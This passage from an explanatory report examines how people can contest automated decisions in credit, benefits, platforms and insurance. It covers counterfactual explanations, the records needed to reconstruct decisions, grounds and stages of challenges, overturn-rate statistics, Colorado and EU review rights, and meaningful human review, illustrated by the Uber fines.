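The American rule covers only credit, unlike the GDPR and the AI Act, but its advantage is that applicants hear about the reasons without having to know the law. Those reasons can still lack detail. Regulation B's sample form includes "excessive obligations in relation to income", and a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The woman with the 44% ratio would learn what the problem was but would not see the €2,000, so she could easily miss the mistake.

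The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal consumer regulator, published two circulars on how these duties apply to algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that a lender that bases credit decisions on complex algorithms can't justify breaking the rules by saying its technology is too complicated to understand, a point the law firm Krieg DeVault repeats. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders not to tick a reason on the sample form unless it accurately reflected why they had refused someone.

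The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the Bureau withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 circular among those withdrawn. The circulars only interpreted the law, so the statute and Regulation B still require specific reasons, and applicants can still sue. The withdrawal probably matters more for enforcement, since the Bureau is no longer publicly committed to this reading.

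### What "with €200 more income" is good for

A counterfactual explanation tells someone which different facts would have changed the outcome. The loan applicant has an income of €2,000 and pays €880 towards her debts, but the bank's limit for debt payments is 40% of income. The bank would have accepted her with €200 more income, because €880 is 40% of €2,200, or with €80 less in debt payments, because €800 is 40% of €2,000. She would also have qualified with €100 more income and €40 less in payments.

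To find such statements, software changes the inputs, runs the model again and looks for a small change that reverses the result. The method takes little work to apply to any system because it doesn't require looking inside the model. But someone has to decide what counts as a small change, and there is no obvious way to compare €200 of income with €80 of debt payments.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, August 2026) examines when counterfactual explanations help someone challenge a decision. Huang and Grote distinguish challenging a decision from recourse, meaning advice on how to get a better result next time. Most research on counterfactuals has been about recourse and assumes that the original decision was right. Advice to "earn €200 more" is reasonable if the bank was right to refuse the applicant, but bad if it got their income wrong. To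 challenge a decision, a person needs information that points to a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review but not necessarily to win it.

A counterfactual can meet that standard if it involves a fact that the organisation was not allowed to use. An applicant who learns that she would have got an interview if she had been white has grounds for demanding a review. This counterfactual is useless as advice because people can't change their race or age. If she learns instead that another internship would have got her the interview, she has advice she can act on but no grounds for a complaint.

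An explanation often gives a person only part of what they need to challenge a decision. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs, and employers rejected him after personality tests. It would have helped him to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. But he would also have had to show that his illness lowered the result and had little effect on how well he could do the job.

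Counterfactuals can also help people see that they are exceptions to a pattern that usually holds. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan for whom a hospital's model predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue. The model would not have predicted this if he ate meat. That is reasonable in general, because vegan diets often contain less iron, but he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He can use the counterfactual to challenge the prediction if he knows enough medicine to see why the pattern doesn't fit him. The tenant with back pay is a similar exception, but she needs only a payslip to see it.

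Counterfactuals are a poor way to find mistakes in the data. If the loan applicant really earns €2,250, a letter telling her that she needed an income of €2,200 would reveal the error. A letter telling her that she needed "€200 more" might not, because she could assume the bank meant €2,450. Telling her that she needed €80 less in debt payments would be equally true but would not reveal the error. Huang and Grote recommend showing people the recorded data and asking whether it is correct.

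The bank can choose among true statements, so it can pick the least embarrassing one. Huang and Grote doubt that the bank could solve this problem by disclosing every relevant counterfactual. A model might reject a woman it would have accepted as a white man, but not as a white woman or as a man of her own race, so testers have to check combinations of characteristics. Three yes-or-no characteristics can be changed, singly or together, in seven ways, and ten can be changed in 1,023.

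They propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with help from a caseworker. Unlimited questions could let someone copy the model or infer sensitive information. The paper is a conceptual analysis and does not include a trial showing how many applicants would find useful grounds this way. Caseworkers are also expensive. The paper's objections raise a problem for the Court's suggestion in the Dun & Bradstreet case. A counterfactual chosen by the company might be easy to understand and still not help the customer contest the decision, which the Court considered the main purpose of the explanation. People can reduce this risk by using their separate right under Article 15 to a copy of their data.

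### When the supplier has the records

All of this assumes that the organisation can find out how it made the decision. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026) that the organisation that owes an explanation often doesn't have the evidence for it. Companies commonly log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the thresholds or the later processing. Suppliers also update or replace the models they host, so a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

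In the constructed city, the provider could update the model on 1 April, a few days after the tenant's suspension. A reviewer who reran her file on 8 April might then get a score of 0.74, below the threshold of 0.80. The update may have fixed a fault, or someone may have corrected her record in the meantime, but nobody could tell which without older records. If the city used the new run to explain her suspension, the explanation would describe a different run from the one that led to it.

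To reconstruct one past decision, the city would need these records:

| Record | In the tenant's case | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Source data as it arrived, with the date | March income of €4,400, from the tax authority | City |
| Inputs as the model received them | Monthly wage of €4,400 | Provider |
| Model version and settings | The version running that night | Provider |
| Prompt and retrieved documents, if a language model took part | None | Provider or its own supplier |
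| Output | Score of 0.86 | Provider and city |
| Threshold and any later rules | Suspend at 0.80 or above | City |
| Human actions | None before the suspension | City |
| Legal rule and policy in force | Regulation on suspending benefit | City |
| Effect and notice | Cancelled April payment, letter to the tenant | City |
| Changes since the decision | Model update on 1 April | Provider and city |

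Someone can spot the back-pay error by comparing the top two rows. If the city has only its own records, it can see the €4,400 and the 0.86 but has to guess what happened between them. Darapaneni and colleagues also want one entry for each handoff when several AI agents pass a case along.

An expert may need a formula that would not explain the decision to a customer in order to check that the explanation is true. The expert in the Vienna case asked for the formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also asked for a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. An organisation therefore needs a short account for the affected person and a detailed record for whoever checks it.

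The city should secure these records in its contract with the provider. The safest arrangement is for the city to receive the inputs, version number and score every night and store them itself. The provider must also keep old versions working, because a version number is useless if nobody can run that version again. The contract should also let the city pass confidential material to a court or data protection authority. A city that never received the information could not hand it over, unlike Dun & Bradstreet, which held the information it was trying to protect.

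Once its high-risk duties apply, the AI Act will require deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A dispute can last much longer, as CK's case shows. It would make more sense to keep the record until the deadline for a challenge has passed and any dispute is over. Keeping it forever would create a privacy problem, because it is full of personal data. Before a tenant needs the record, the city has to test whether someone can use it to repeat the decision.

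### Two letters about the same suspension

The tenant normally earns €1,100 a month. In March she received that plus €3,300 in back pay. Under the constructed city's rules, one-off payments don't count as regular income. A poor letter could read:

> We use an automated system to protect public funds. It considers your income, rent, household size and other factors. The system has identified an increased risk of overpayment in your case, and we have suspended your housing benefit. You can contact our service centre with any questions.

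An adequate one could read:

> We have suspended your housing benefit from the payment due on 1 April. Our records show that your employer paid you €4,400 in March and €1,100 in each of the six months before. Our software treated the €4,400 as your new monthly wage and suspended your benefit before any member of staff had looked at your case. It would not have done so if your March income had been €1,100. Section 12 of the housing benefit regulations allows us to suspend payments when a tenant's regular income appears to be above €2,100 a month. One-off payments, such as back pay or a bonus, do not count. If the €4,400 is wrong or includes a one-off payment, you can call or write to us and send your March payslip. A reviewer who can restore your benefit will then decide within ten working days, and we will keep paying you until they do. You can also ask for a copy of the records we used.

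The city could send the poor letter to all 400 people it suspends that day without changing a word. It vaguely describes the system and contains nothing about the tenant's own case. She can't object to an "increased risk" except by insisting that she has done nothing wrong. The adequate letter gives her a figure to compare with her payslip and a rule under which back pay doesn't count, so she can see that the city made a mistake and how to prove it.

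The adequate letter leaves out the score of 0.86, which the tenant could neither check nor dispute, although she can get it by asking for the records. The letter also contains no weights or formulas, so the provider would struggle to argue that it reveals a trade secret. A tenant can't easily change what her employer reports to the tax authority, so the city has little reason to worry that detailed letters will teach people how to avoid detection.

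To write the sentence about €1,100 truthfully, the city has to rerun the same version of the model with only that figure changed. Doing this for 400 suspensions a day takes little extra computing. Sometimes no single change will reverse the result, and the letter will have to name two or three facts that mattered together. In other cases, the city may find no explanation that a tenant could understand. Its framework allows no suspension without reasons, so those cases would have to go to a caseworker before the money stops.

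## Challenging a decision: grounds, channels and judges

Once the tenant in the constructed city has read the adequate letter, she can respond in several ways that are easy to confuse. If she writes that the letter arrived after her payment had already been missed, she is making a complaint, which concerns the city's conduct and leaves the suspension in place. If she asks where the €4,400 came from, she is requesting an explanation. If she asks her employer to spread any future back pay over several months, she is seeking recourse, because she accepts the decision and tries to change her own situation. She challenges the suspension only when she demands that the city withdraw it and gives a ground, such as a payslip showing the back pay.

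People rarely label their letters this way. A tenant who writes "I don't understand why you stopped my money" probably wants the money back, but the city could treat her letter as a question, send the same explanation again and close the file. It would be safer to treat every message that disputes a suspension as a challenge and ask for the ground afterwards.

### Five grounds for a challenge

| Ground | Example in the constructed city | Who can put it right |
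|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts | The tax authority put another person's wages on the tenant's record | The reviewer |
| Wrong inference | The record is accurate, but the model takes one month's back pay for a new monthly wage | The reviewer for her case; the city and the provider for everyone with back pay |
| Rule misapplied | The software counts a disability allowance as income, although the regulations exclude it | The reviewer for one case; the city for all of them |
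| Unacceptable rule | The €2,100 income limit is the same for a single person and a family of five | The legislature, or a court if the limit breaks a higher law |
| Unlawful system | No statute allows the city to suspend benefit without a human decision | A court or the data protection authority |

The grounds can overlap. The decision about the tenant's back pay rests on a wrong inference, but the city also misapplied a rule, since one-off payments don't count under its regulations. *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) uses a simpler division between disputing the explanation and disputing the justification.

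The ground for a challenge determines who can help. A caseworker can't rewrite the income limit, so a tenant who tells the reviewer that the limit is unfair will lose even if she is right. A tenant who earns too much could still get her suspension annulled if the city had no legal basis for automating it.

A decision can be wrong even when every fact is right and nobody has misapplied a rule. In *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) point out that a tool based on probabilities produces some errors even when it works as intended. To challenge such an error, the affected person needs to raise something the software never considered, and Landau and colleagues argue that she must be allowed to. If the law's test is "medical necessity", for instance, the factors in the software can't be the only way to prove it.

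### Six stages and who can block them

Diakopoulos describes an idealised challenge in six stages. In the constructed city, someone could block it at every one:

1. **Discovering the harm.** The city could send no letter. The problem is worse in hiring, where an applicant who hears nothing doesn't know whether software rejected her or whether anyone read her application.
2. **Getting an explanation.** The city could send the vague letter about an "increased risk", or the provider could refuse to hand over the model's inputs.
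3. **Deciding whether to challenge.** Many tenants would give up here because they can't take time off work or find a lawyer. The city could make this more likely with a short deadline.
4. **Making the argument.** The city controls the form. If the form offers "I have moved" and "my rent has changed" but has no space for anything else, the tenant can't mention her back pay.
5. **Hearing the other side.** The city could reply that nine in ten suspensions are right, which is true but irrelevant to hers.
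6. **Getting a resolution.** The reviewer could refuse, or take so long that the tenant has already borrowed the rent.

Winning doesn't guarantee that anything happens, so there is arguably a seventh stage, in which the city carries out the decision.

### How operators responded in 43 real cases

In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people challenge AI systems and the organisations behind them. They searched a public database of AI incidents, earlier academic studies and news reports, and found 87 candidate cases. They kept 43 in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, and stopped adding cases when further ones revealed nothing new. One researcher coded every case from media reports, official statements and legal documents, and two others each checked half. The coder and reviewers disagreed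 about 12 cases, mostly because the reviewer had found more evidence, and resolved these together.

One of the organisations' six main tactics was to deny responsibility. Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, argued that discrimination law didn't apply to it because employers make the hiring decisions. A court rejected the argument, but the case is unresolved. Air Canada claimed that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the airline had to compensate the customer the chatbot had misled.

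Other organisations denied or played down the harm. When Arkansas used an algorithm to allocate home care, officials emphasised that some people had received more hours, although nearly half had their hours cut substantially. Organisations also tried to restrict who could challenge them and where. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company based in New York, argued unsuccessfully that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply to it.

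Some officials defended the algorithm as the better choice. Arkansas called its system "much more objective" than human assessors. In Detroit, where a false facial recognition match led police to accuse a woman who was eight months pregnant, the police chief blamed poor investigative work rather than the technology. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that such a defence can be correct, but it also reduces the pressure to change the system.

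The remaining tactics were secrecy and delay. Idaho claimed that its formula for setting disabled residents' care budgets was a trade secret. Arkansas made adjustments for individual plaintiffs but resisted changing the algorithm. Amazon appealed a fine while continuing the practice that led to it.

Courts rejected several of these arguments, but the challengers still had to spend time and money answering them. In the Idaho case, after the state had blocked access to the formula, the plaintiffs argued that the state had given them no meaningful chance to contest the cuts. This was easier to prove than a flaw in a formula they couldn't see. In 2017 they secured a replacement system, but the state had still not fully implemented it by 2026, fourteen years after the dispute began.

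Other disputes ended within a year. In 2020 the UK government withdrew an algorithm that had assigned A-level grades to school leavers. The harm was obvious, everyone knew who had caused it, and the government could use teachers' grades instead. Pi and colleagues found the same conditions in three other disputes that ended quickly. In the constructed city, caseworkers could easily check tenants' incomes instead, as they presumably did before the city bought the model.

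The study can't show how common each tactic is or how often challenges succeed, because it covers only cases that attracted public attention. It leaves out cases where a city quietly restores a tenant's benefit or a tenant gives up. Some of its 43 cases, such as protests against data centres and military contracts, aren't challenges to a decision about a person. The study is more useful as a list of what a challenger should prepare for.

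### Why an explanation may not win the case

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (May 2026), Freiesleben, Meding and König argued that the usual explanations of a model's output are too weak to overturn a decision. They asked what evidence should, by an organisation's own standards, persuade it to reverse one.

Suppose a bank wants to lend only to people with more than an 80% chance of repaying. An applicant's true chance is the chance for people with her actual characteristics. The bank doesn't know this number, so it relies on a model's estimate, calculated from a file that may contain mistakes. Freiesleben and colleagues call the decision "epistemically contestable" if only one of the two numbers is above 80%. An applicant with a true chance of 85% and an estimate of 75% has been wrongly refused in this sense, even if she would later have lost her job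 and defaulted. They call a refusal "normatively contestable" if the applicant would in fact have repaid, but nobody can observe that when the bank decides.

Suppose that LIME, the tool that approximates a model near one case, indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved this applicant's chances. That seems absurd, so the model is probably wrong somewhere. But it could be wrong about applicants who ask for €12,000 and right about her, who asked for €10,000. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for counterfactuals and for Anchors, a method that finds a set of facts sufficient to fix the outcome. Even when the applicant's intuition is correct, its conflict with the explanation shows only that the model has an error somewhere near her case. Most models have errors somewhere, so this gives the bank little reason to reverse her refusal.

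They propose three kinds of stronger evidence:

- **Disagreement between equally good models.** When a bank trains a model, it makes some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. With other choices it would have got a model that was just as accurate overall but might have treated this applicant differently.
- **Wrong recorded facts.** The applicant shows that the bank has the wrong income, then runs the model with the correct one to see whether the outcome changes.
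- **Overruling evidence.** The person brings in a relevant fact that the model never used. A student accused of cheating could show earlier drafts of her essay.

A simple calculation supports using model disagreement. Suppose the bank trains 100 equally good models, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 accept her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of getting her case wrong.

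The 30% is weaker evidence against the refusal than it sounds, because it describes how the bank produces models, not the probability that this refusal is wrong. If refusing her is correct, the bank happened to pick one of the 70 models that gave the right answer. A 70–30 split is a good reason for a person to review the case, but I don't expect it to settle whether the refusal was wrong.

Overruling evidence is also hard to weigh in practice. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra evidence can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the decision-maker uses it optimally, but a university has no model for how much an early draft should count, so a person has to judge. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that their proposals would be expensive and could expose company secrets, but reply that an organisation that can't support challenges perhaps shouldn't automate the decision.

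A more basic limitation is that they hold organisations to the organisations' own standards. This helps with wrong facts and wrong inferences, but not with an unacceptable rule or an unlawful system. The Dutch childcare benefits algorithm, another of the 43 cases, treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. A parent who learned this from an explanation would have had a strong objection without having to prove that the algorithm predicted badly. An explanation can also be enough if the aim is only to get a review, the lower standard that Huang and Grote use. The tenant in the constructed city needs both the letter, to learn what to look for, and her payslip, to win the case.

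Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people a right to all three kinds of evidence. Their argument is most convincing for recorded facts, which people can request and correct, and for new evidence, because Article 22 lets people express their point of view. For model disagreement, the argument relies largely on a recital about minimising errors, which is a weaker basis.

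### Colorado's right to a review

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* will give people a right to human review. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in fields such as jobs, housing, lending, insurance and public benefits. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that a human makes if the software's output materially influences them. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the organisation must describe the software's role and tell the person about their rights. The person can then ask to correct inaccurate data and to have a trained reviewer reconsider the decision.

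The organisation has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the statute doesn't define. A lender could argue that reviewing a refused €200 loan, which might take half an hour of staff time, costs more than the loan would earn. On that reading, the right would be weakest for small decisions made in large numbers, the kind organisations are most likely to automate.

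The state attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January, and these could narrow the exception. In August, the Colorado Department of Law (2026) proposed factors for judging what is commercially reasonable. The law firm Seyfarth reports that this draft included a presumption in favour of review for some outcomes. A revised draft followed on 6 October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the section on human review still went too far, because the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. The objection omits the statute's requirements that the reviewer consider the primary evidence and not default to the software's output. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

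A person who doesn't get a review can't sue under the new law but keeps any rights under other laws. Only the attorney general can enforce it, usually after giving the organisation 60 days to fix the violation. According to Crenshaw, the department plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. The law excludes some fraud-prevention technology, so an agency with a system like the constructed city's might argue that looking for overpayments counts as preventing fraud.

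California's rules start on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that businesses there must let people either opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it, with some exceptions. But the rules apply only if the software substantially replaces human decision-making, so they cover fewer systems than Colorado's.

### Complaints under the AI Act

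Article 85 of the EU AI Act allows anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act to complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks AI systems. The complainant doesn't have to be an affected person, so a union or a tenants' association could complain about the hypothetical city's system.

Article 85, in the Act's section on remedies, allows complaints to the authority but doesn't provide a way to challenge an individual decision. The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work, but the article sets no deadline and doesn't require it to decide the complainant's case. If the authority finds a violation, it can order the city or the provider to correct the system, but it can't award the tenant her benefit. A GDPR complaint to a data protection authority gives her somewhat more recourse, because she can go to court if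 the authority doesn't report on its progress or the outcome within three months.

Until the high-risk duties apply, Article 85 also gives her few grounds for complaint. She could report a banned practice but not the city's failure to assign competent people to oversee the model.

### Appeals against online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) offers the most developed system of appeals, covering decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. Software makes many of these decisions. Except on small platforms, users have at least six months to appeal to the platform for free, and the platform may not decide the appeal by automated means alone. Users can also go to a certified outside body, whose decision doesn't bind the platform. Hughes (2026), who runs one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, notes in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that these bodies must be independent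 and charge users little or nothing.

Platforms' internal appeals are free and easy to find, and many people use them. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) cites European Commission figures from February showing that users contested 165 million moderation decisions inside the platforms over two years, and that the platforms reversed about 30%, or nearly 50 million. Outside bodies examined just over 1,800 disputes in the first half of 2025, according to Agence Europe. If the internal appeals were spread evenly over the two years, there were around 23,000 of them for each dispute the outside bodies examined.

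The outside bodies are growing quickly from this low base. In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible cases in the last month as in the first (*Transparency Report*, 2026). When it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time, overturning 52% of decisions to remove content and 63% of decisions to leave it up. People probably take the more doubtful decisions to an outside body, so these figures don't mean that platforms get most decisions wrong. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, used 2025 data from several of these bodies and found that their effectiveness depends on whether platforms take part and share information.

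Most of these appeals are about the platforms' own rules. Agence Europe reports that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' terms and conditions. A user can therefore win by showing, for example, that a platform misapplied its rule on nudity, but will find it harder to argue that the rule is unacceptable.

### What an overturn rate can and can't show

Some of the best data on appeals comes from American health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans within Medicare, the US public programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. They often require a doctor to get approval before giving a treatment. The figures below cover all their denials of such requests and don't show which ones involved AI.

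In 2024, patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of denials, and insurers partly or fully reversed 80.7% of those, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Insurers therefore reversed about 9.3% of all denials on appeal and upheld about 2.2%. Nobody appealed the other 88.5%, so those denials were not re-examined.

We can't tell from this how many of the 100 denials were wrong. If the appeals were all decided correctly, the number is between 8, if none of the other 90 denials were wrong, and 98, if all of them were. We could estimate it at 80 if people appealed at random, but they don't. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, although some are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can.

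The newest figures, from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), show that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials of non-urgent requests in 2025. This analysis and the one that found 80.7% cover different insurers and requests, so the rate hasn't necessarily fallen. Insurers also don't have to publish how many appeals they received, so we can't repeat the calculation for 2025.

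According to KFF, a high overturn rate may mean that the insurer was wrong to deny the request, or that the doctor left out documents and supplied them on appeal. The appeals process can also affect the rate. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages plans to look more carefully at the first appeal. Privately managed Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace have no automatic outside review. Insurers overturned only 47% of appealed denials in the Medicaid plans and 43% in the marketplace plans.

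The overturn rate can be misleading, as the constructed city shows. Suppose 20 of the 40 people it wrongly suspends in a day object, along with 5 people it suspended correctly, and the reviewer gets every case right. The overturn rate is 20 out of 25, or 80%, although only 10% of the suspensions were wrong. If the city then adds an online button that makes objecting easier, 30 wrongly suspended people might object, along with 120 who were suspended correctly. The overturn rate would fall to 20%, even though the city would correct ten more mistakes a day.

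A city that wants to know its error rate therefore has to re-examine a random sample of decisions that nobody challenged. Challenges still help show what goes wrong. Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies monitor the number and content of challenges, since a high number may indicate a flawed system. A low number is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the decisions are good or that people have given up.

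### Challenging alone or together

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued for an individual right to contest decisions, in addition to the advance checks on systems that were the main focus of American proposals at the time. They based it on due process, the legal tradition that people should get a fair hearing before or after the state takes something from them. Such a right is useful even though few people appeal, because regulators' checks don't correct individual mistakes. An audit can find that a model is accurate for 90% of tenants, but it doesn't help the tenant whose back pay the model misread and who has the payslip to show it.

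Kaminski and Urban showed that a right to contest can set precise rules or a broad standard, and can cover only the procedure or also what counts as a good reason to contest. American law on credit card bills, for example, lists the errors a customer can dispute and gives the card company deadlines. The GDPR just gives people a right to contest a decision, a right that Kaminski and Urban called "barely articulated". The card customer is probably better off, because she knows what to claim and when she should get an answer.

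*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) gives another reason for letting people challenge decisions. People are more willing to accept a decision, even one that goes against them, if they understand the reasons and can get a "credible second look". But an organisation could offer a polite hearing to make people accept bad decisions, so Abiri wants remedies that can correct the rules as well as the outcomes.

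Individual challenges depend on people who often have little money, time or legal knowledge, and each one usually corrects only one case. A group can share the cost of a lawyer and an expert, and can notice a pattern that no member could see alone. If a tenants' association collects 50 letters in which the city misread a tenant's back pay, it can show that the software regularly makes this mistake. The GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue for them, and member states can allow such organisations to act without being asked.

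Groups don't always get individuals what they need either. In the cases Pi and colleagues studied, the chatbot company Character.AI restricted minors' access after public pressure and coordinated lawsuits, but before any individual lawsuit was resolved. Arkansas, by contrast, gave people back pay for lost care but resisted an audit of its algorithm. A group is also little help to someone whose record contains another person's wages, because nobody else has the same problem.

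AI could make individual challenges easier by helping people write them. This would help tenants who struggle with official letters, but it could also overwhelm the reviewers. Landau and colleagues mention a similar risk, that AI bots could flood government agencies with comments, and call for research on it. If the constructed city received 300 objections a day instead of 25, it would need far more reviewers to meet its ten-day limit.

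The city can reduce the need for group action by learning from individual challenges. If 15 of the 20 successful objections in a day concern back pay, the city should change how the system handles back pay. It can also search its records for other tenants with one unusually high month of income, check their cases and restore the benefit where the decision was wrong, even if the tenant never objected.

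## Human review that can change the outcome

In the constructed city, a caseworker could review an automated suspension before it takes effect, or a reviewer could do so after the tenant objects. The GDPR relies on both kinds of review, as Levitina explains in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*. In either case, the person needs real influence over the outcome, which lawyers call meaningful human involvement. Otherwise the city could claim that its decisions are no longer automated just because an employee confirms 400 of them a day.

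### What a reviewer needs

European guidelines on Article 22 require a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. According to Levitina, they also expect reviewers to consider several sources of information, so that they don't rely too heavily on the software's output. In practice, a reviewer needs five things:

- **Authority to decide otherwise.** The caseworker can restore the payment herself. If she needs a manager's signature to restore it but not to confirm the suspension, she has more authority in one direction than in the other.
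- **Access to the reasons and the file.** She can see the €4,400 that the software treated as a monthly wage, and she can open the tenant's payslips. A score of 0.86 on its own gives her nothing to check.
- **Competence.** She knows that one-off payments don't count as regular income, and that the model handles irregular incomes badly.
- **Time.** She can read the file and, if necessary, call the tenant.
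- **Freedom from penalty.** Her manager doesn't mark her down for reversing suspensions or for closing fewer cases than a colleague who confirms everything.

Herman Veluwenkamp and Stefan Buijsman reduce this to two conditions in *Design for Operator Contestability* (2025). The person overseeing a system must have access to the relevant reasons, and the authority and mental capacity to act on them. They hold the system's designers responsible for making this possible, and say designers should build in "defeaters", information that gives the reviewer a reason to doubt an output. In the constructed city, the screen could warn the caseworker that the tenant's March income was four times her usual wage. The caseworker would then know where to look, which she might not if she had only the whole file.

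The two conditions cover most of the list, since a reviewer with five minutes per case hardly has the capacity to act on what she finds. They cover freedom from penalty less well. A caseworker can have full formal power to reverse a suspension and still avoid using it because doing so would harm her career.

### How Uber came to be fined €825 million

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the AP, fined Uber €824.99 million over decisions that it found no human had reviewed. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation representing 171 drivers, had filed a collective complaint with the French data protection regulator in 2020 and added to it in 2021, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The AP led the investigation, with the French regulator's cooperation, because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

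The European Data Protection Board's official summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged suspected fraud, such as taking a detour to raise the fare or accepting a trip without intending to complete it. It also temporarily deactivated accounts when customers rated drivers too low, and made the deactivation permanent if the low ratings continued. Drivers lost all income from Uber while their accounts were closed.

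The AP found that Uber had violated the GDPR's prohibition on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about how it made those decisions. The second breach made the first harder to challenge, because a driver who doesn't know that software closed his account has little reason to demand human review. The regulator also found that Uber had since stopped both violations.

Uber called the fine disproportionate and appealed. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber told Reuters drivers could dispute suspensions and its policies included human review. It said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and denied ever automating a permanent deactivation. According to DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026), Uber said it "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently through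 software alone, which would imply that it once did. This may only be loose wording, but whether Uber ever automated permanent deactivations is the main fact in dispute. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* notes that neither side has published the full decision, so outsiders can't compare the evidence.

Uber also argued that the problem was small because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud. The AP has not published a total. It based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) calculates the fine at about 1.85% of turnover, a little under half the legal maximum of 4%.

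None of this money goes to the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in 2024, for sending their data to the United States. Uber is contesting both. The drivers waited about six years for a ruling on the deactivations themselves, and a court could still overturn it.

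### The reviewers Uber said it had

Three years earlier, in 2021, the Amsterdam district court had considered a harder question about the same company, which was how to treat human review when nobody can tell what the reviewers did. Drivers from the UK and Portugal had sued Uber after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour, that specialists in its risk team then investigated by hand, and that at least two of them had to agree before it closed an account. The court accepted this and found that Article 22 didn't apply.

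The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. The court concluded that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, so the decisions counted as fully automated. It ordered Uber to give drivers information about how it had made the decisions.

The 2026 fine was imposed because no human was involved, whereas in the 2023 case humans were involved but Uber failed to prove that they influenced the decisions. An organisation that relies on human review therefore needs records of it. In the constructed city, the entry "reviewed by caseworker 7" would prove little. A record that she opened the payslips, noticed the back pay and restored the benefit would be much stronger evidence, as would a record of how often she disagrees with the software.

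According to PPC Land, the draft guidance that the AP put out for consultation in March 2025 would also require reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and to use it when the case calls for it. Reviewers who never overruled the algorithm would fail the second requirement, unless it made no mistakes.

### What the Platform Work Directive adds

Since the Uber case began, the European Union has adopted *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, for people who find work through apps. It covers employees and, for most of its rules on algorithms, the self-employed. It is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and the platform can't avoid this by getting the worker's consent or by arguing that its contract requires automation.

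The platform must also give written reasons for such a decision no later than the day it takes effect. The worker can discuss the facts with a contact person and ask the platform to review the decision. The platform then has two weeks to send a precise, reasoned reply in writing. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation.

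These deadlines are a clear improvement on a right to contest alone. But a courier who works six days a week could still lose 12 days' earnings during the two-week wait for a reply.

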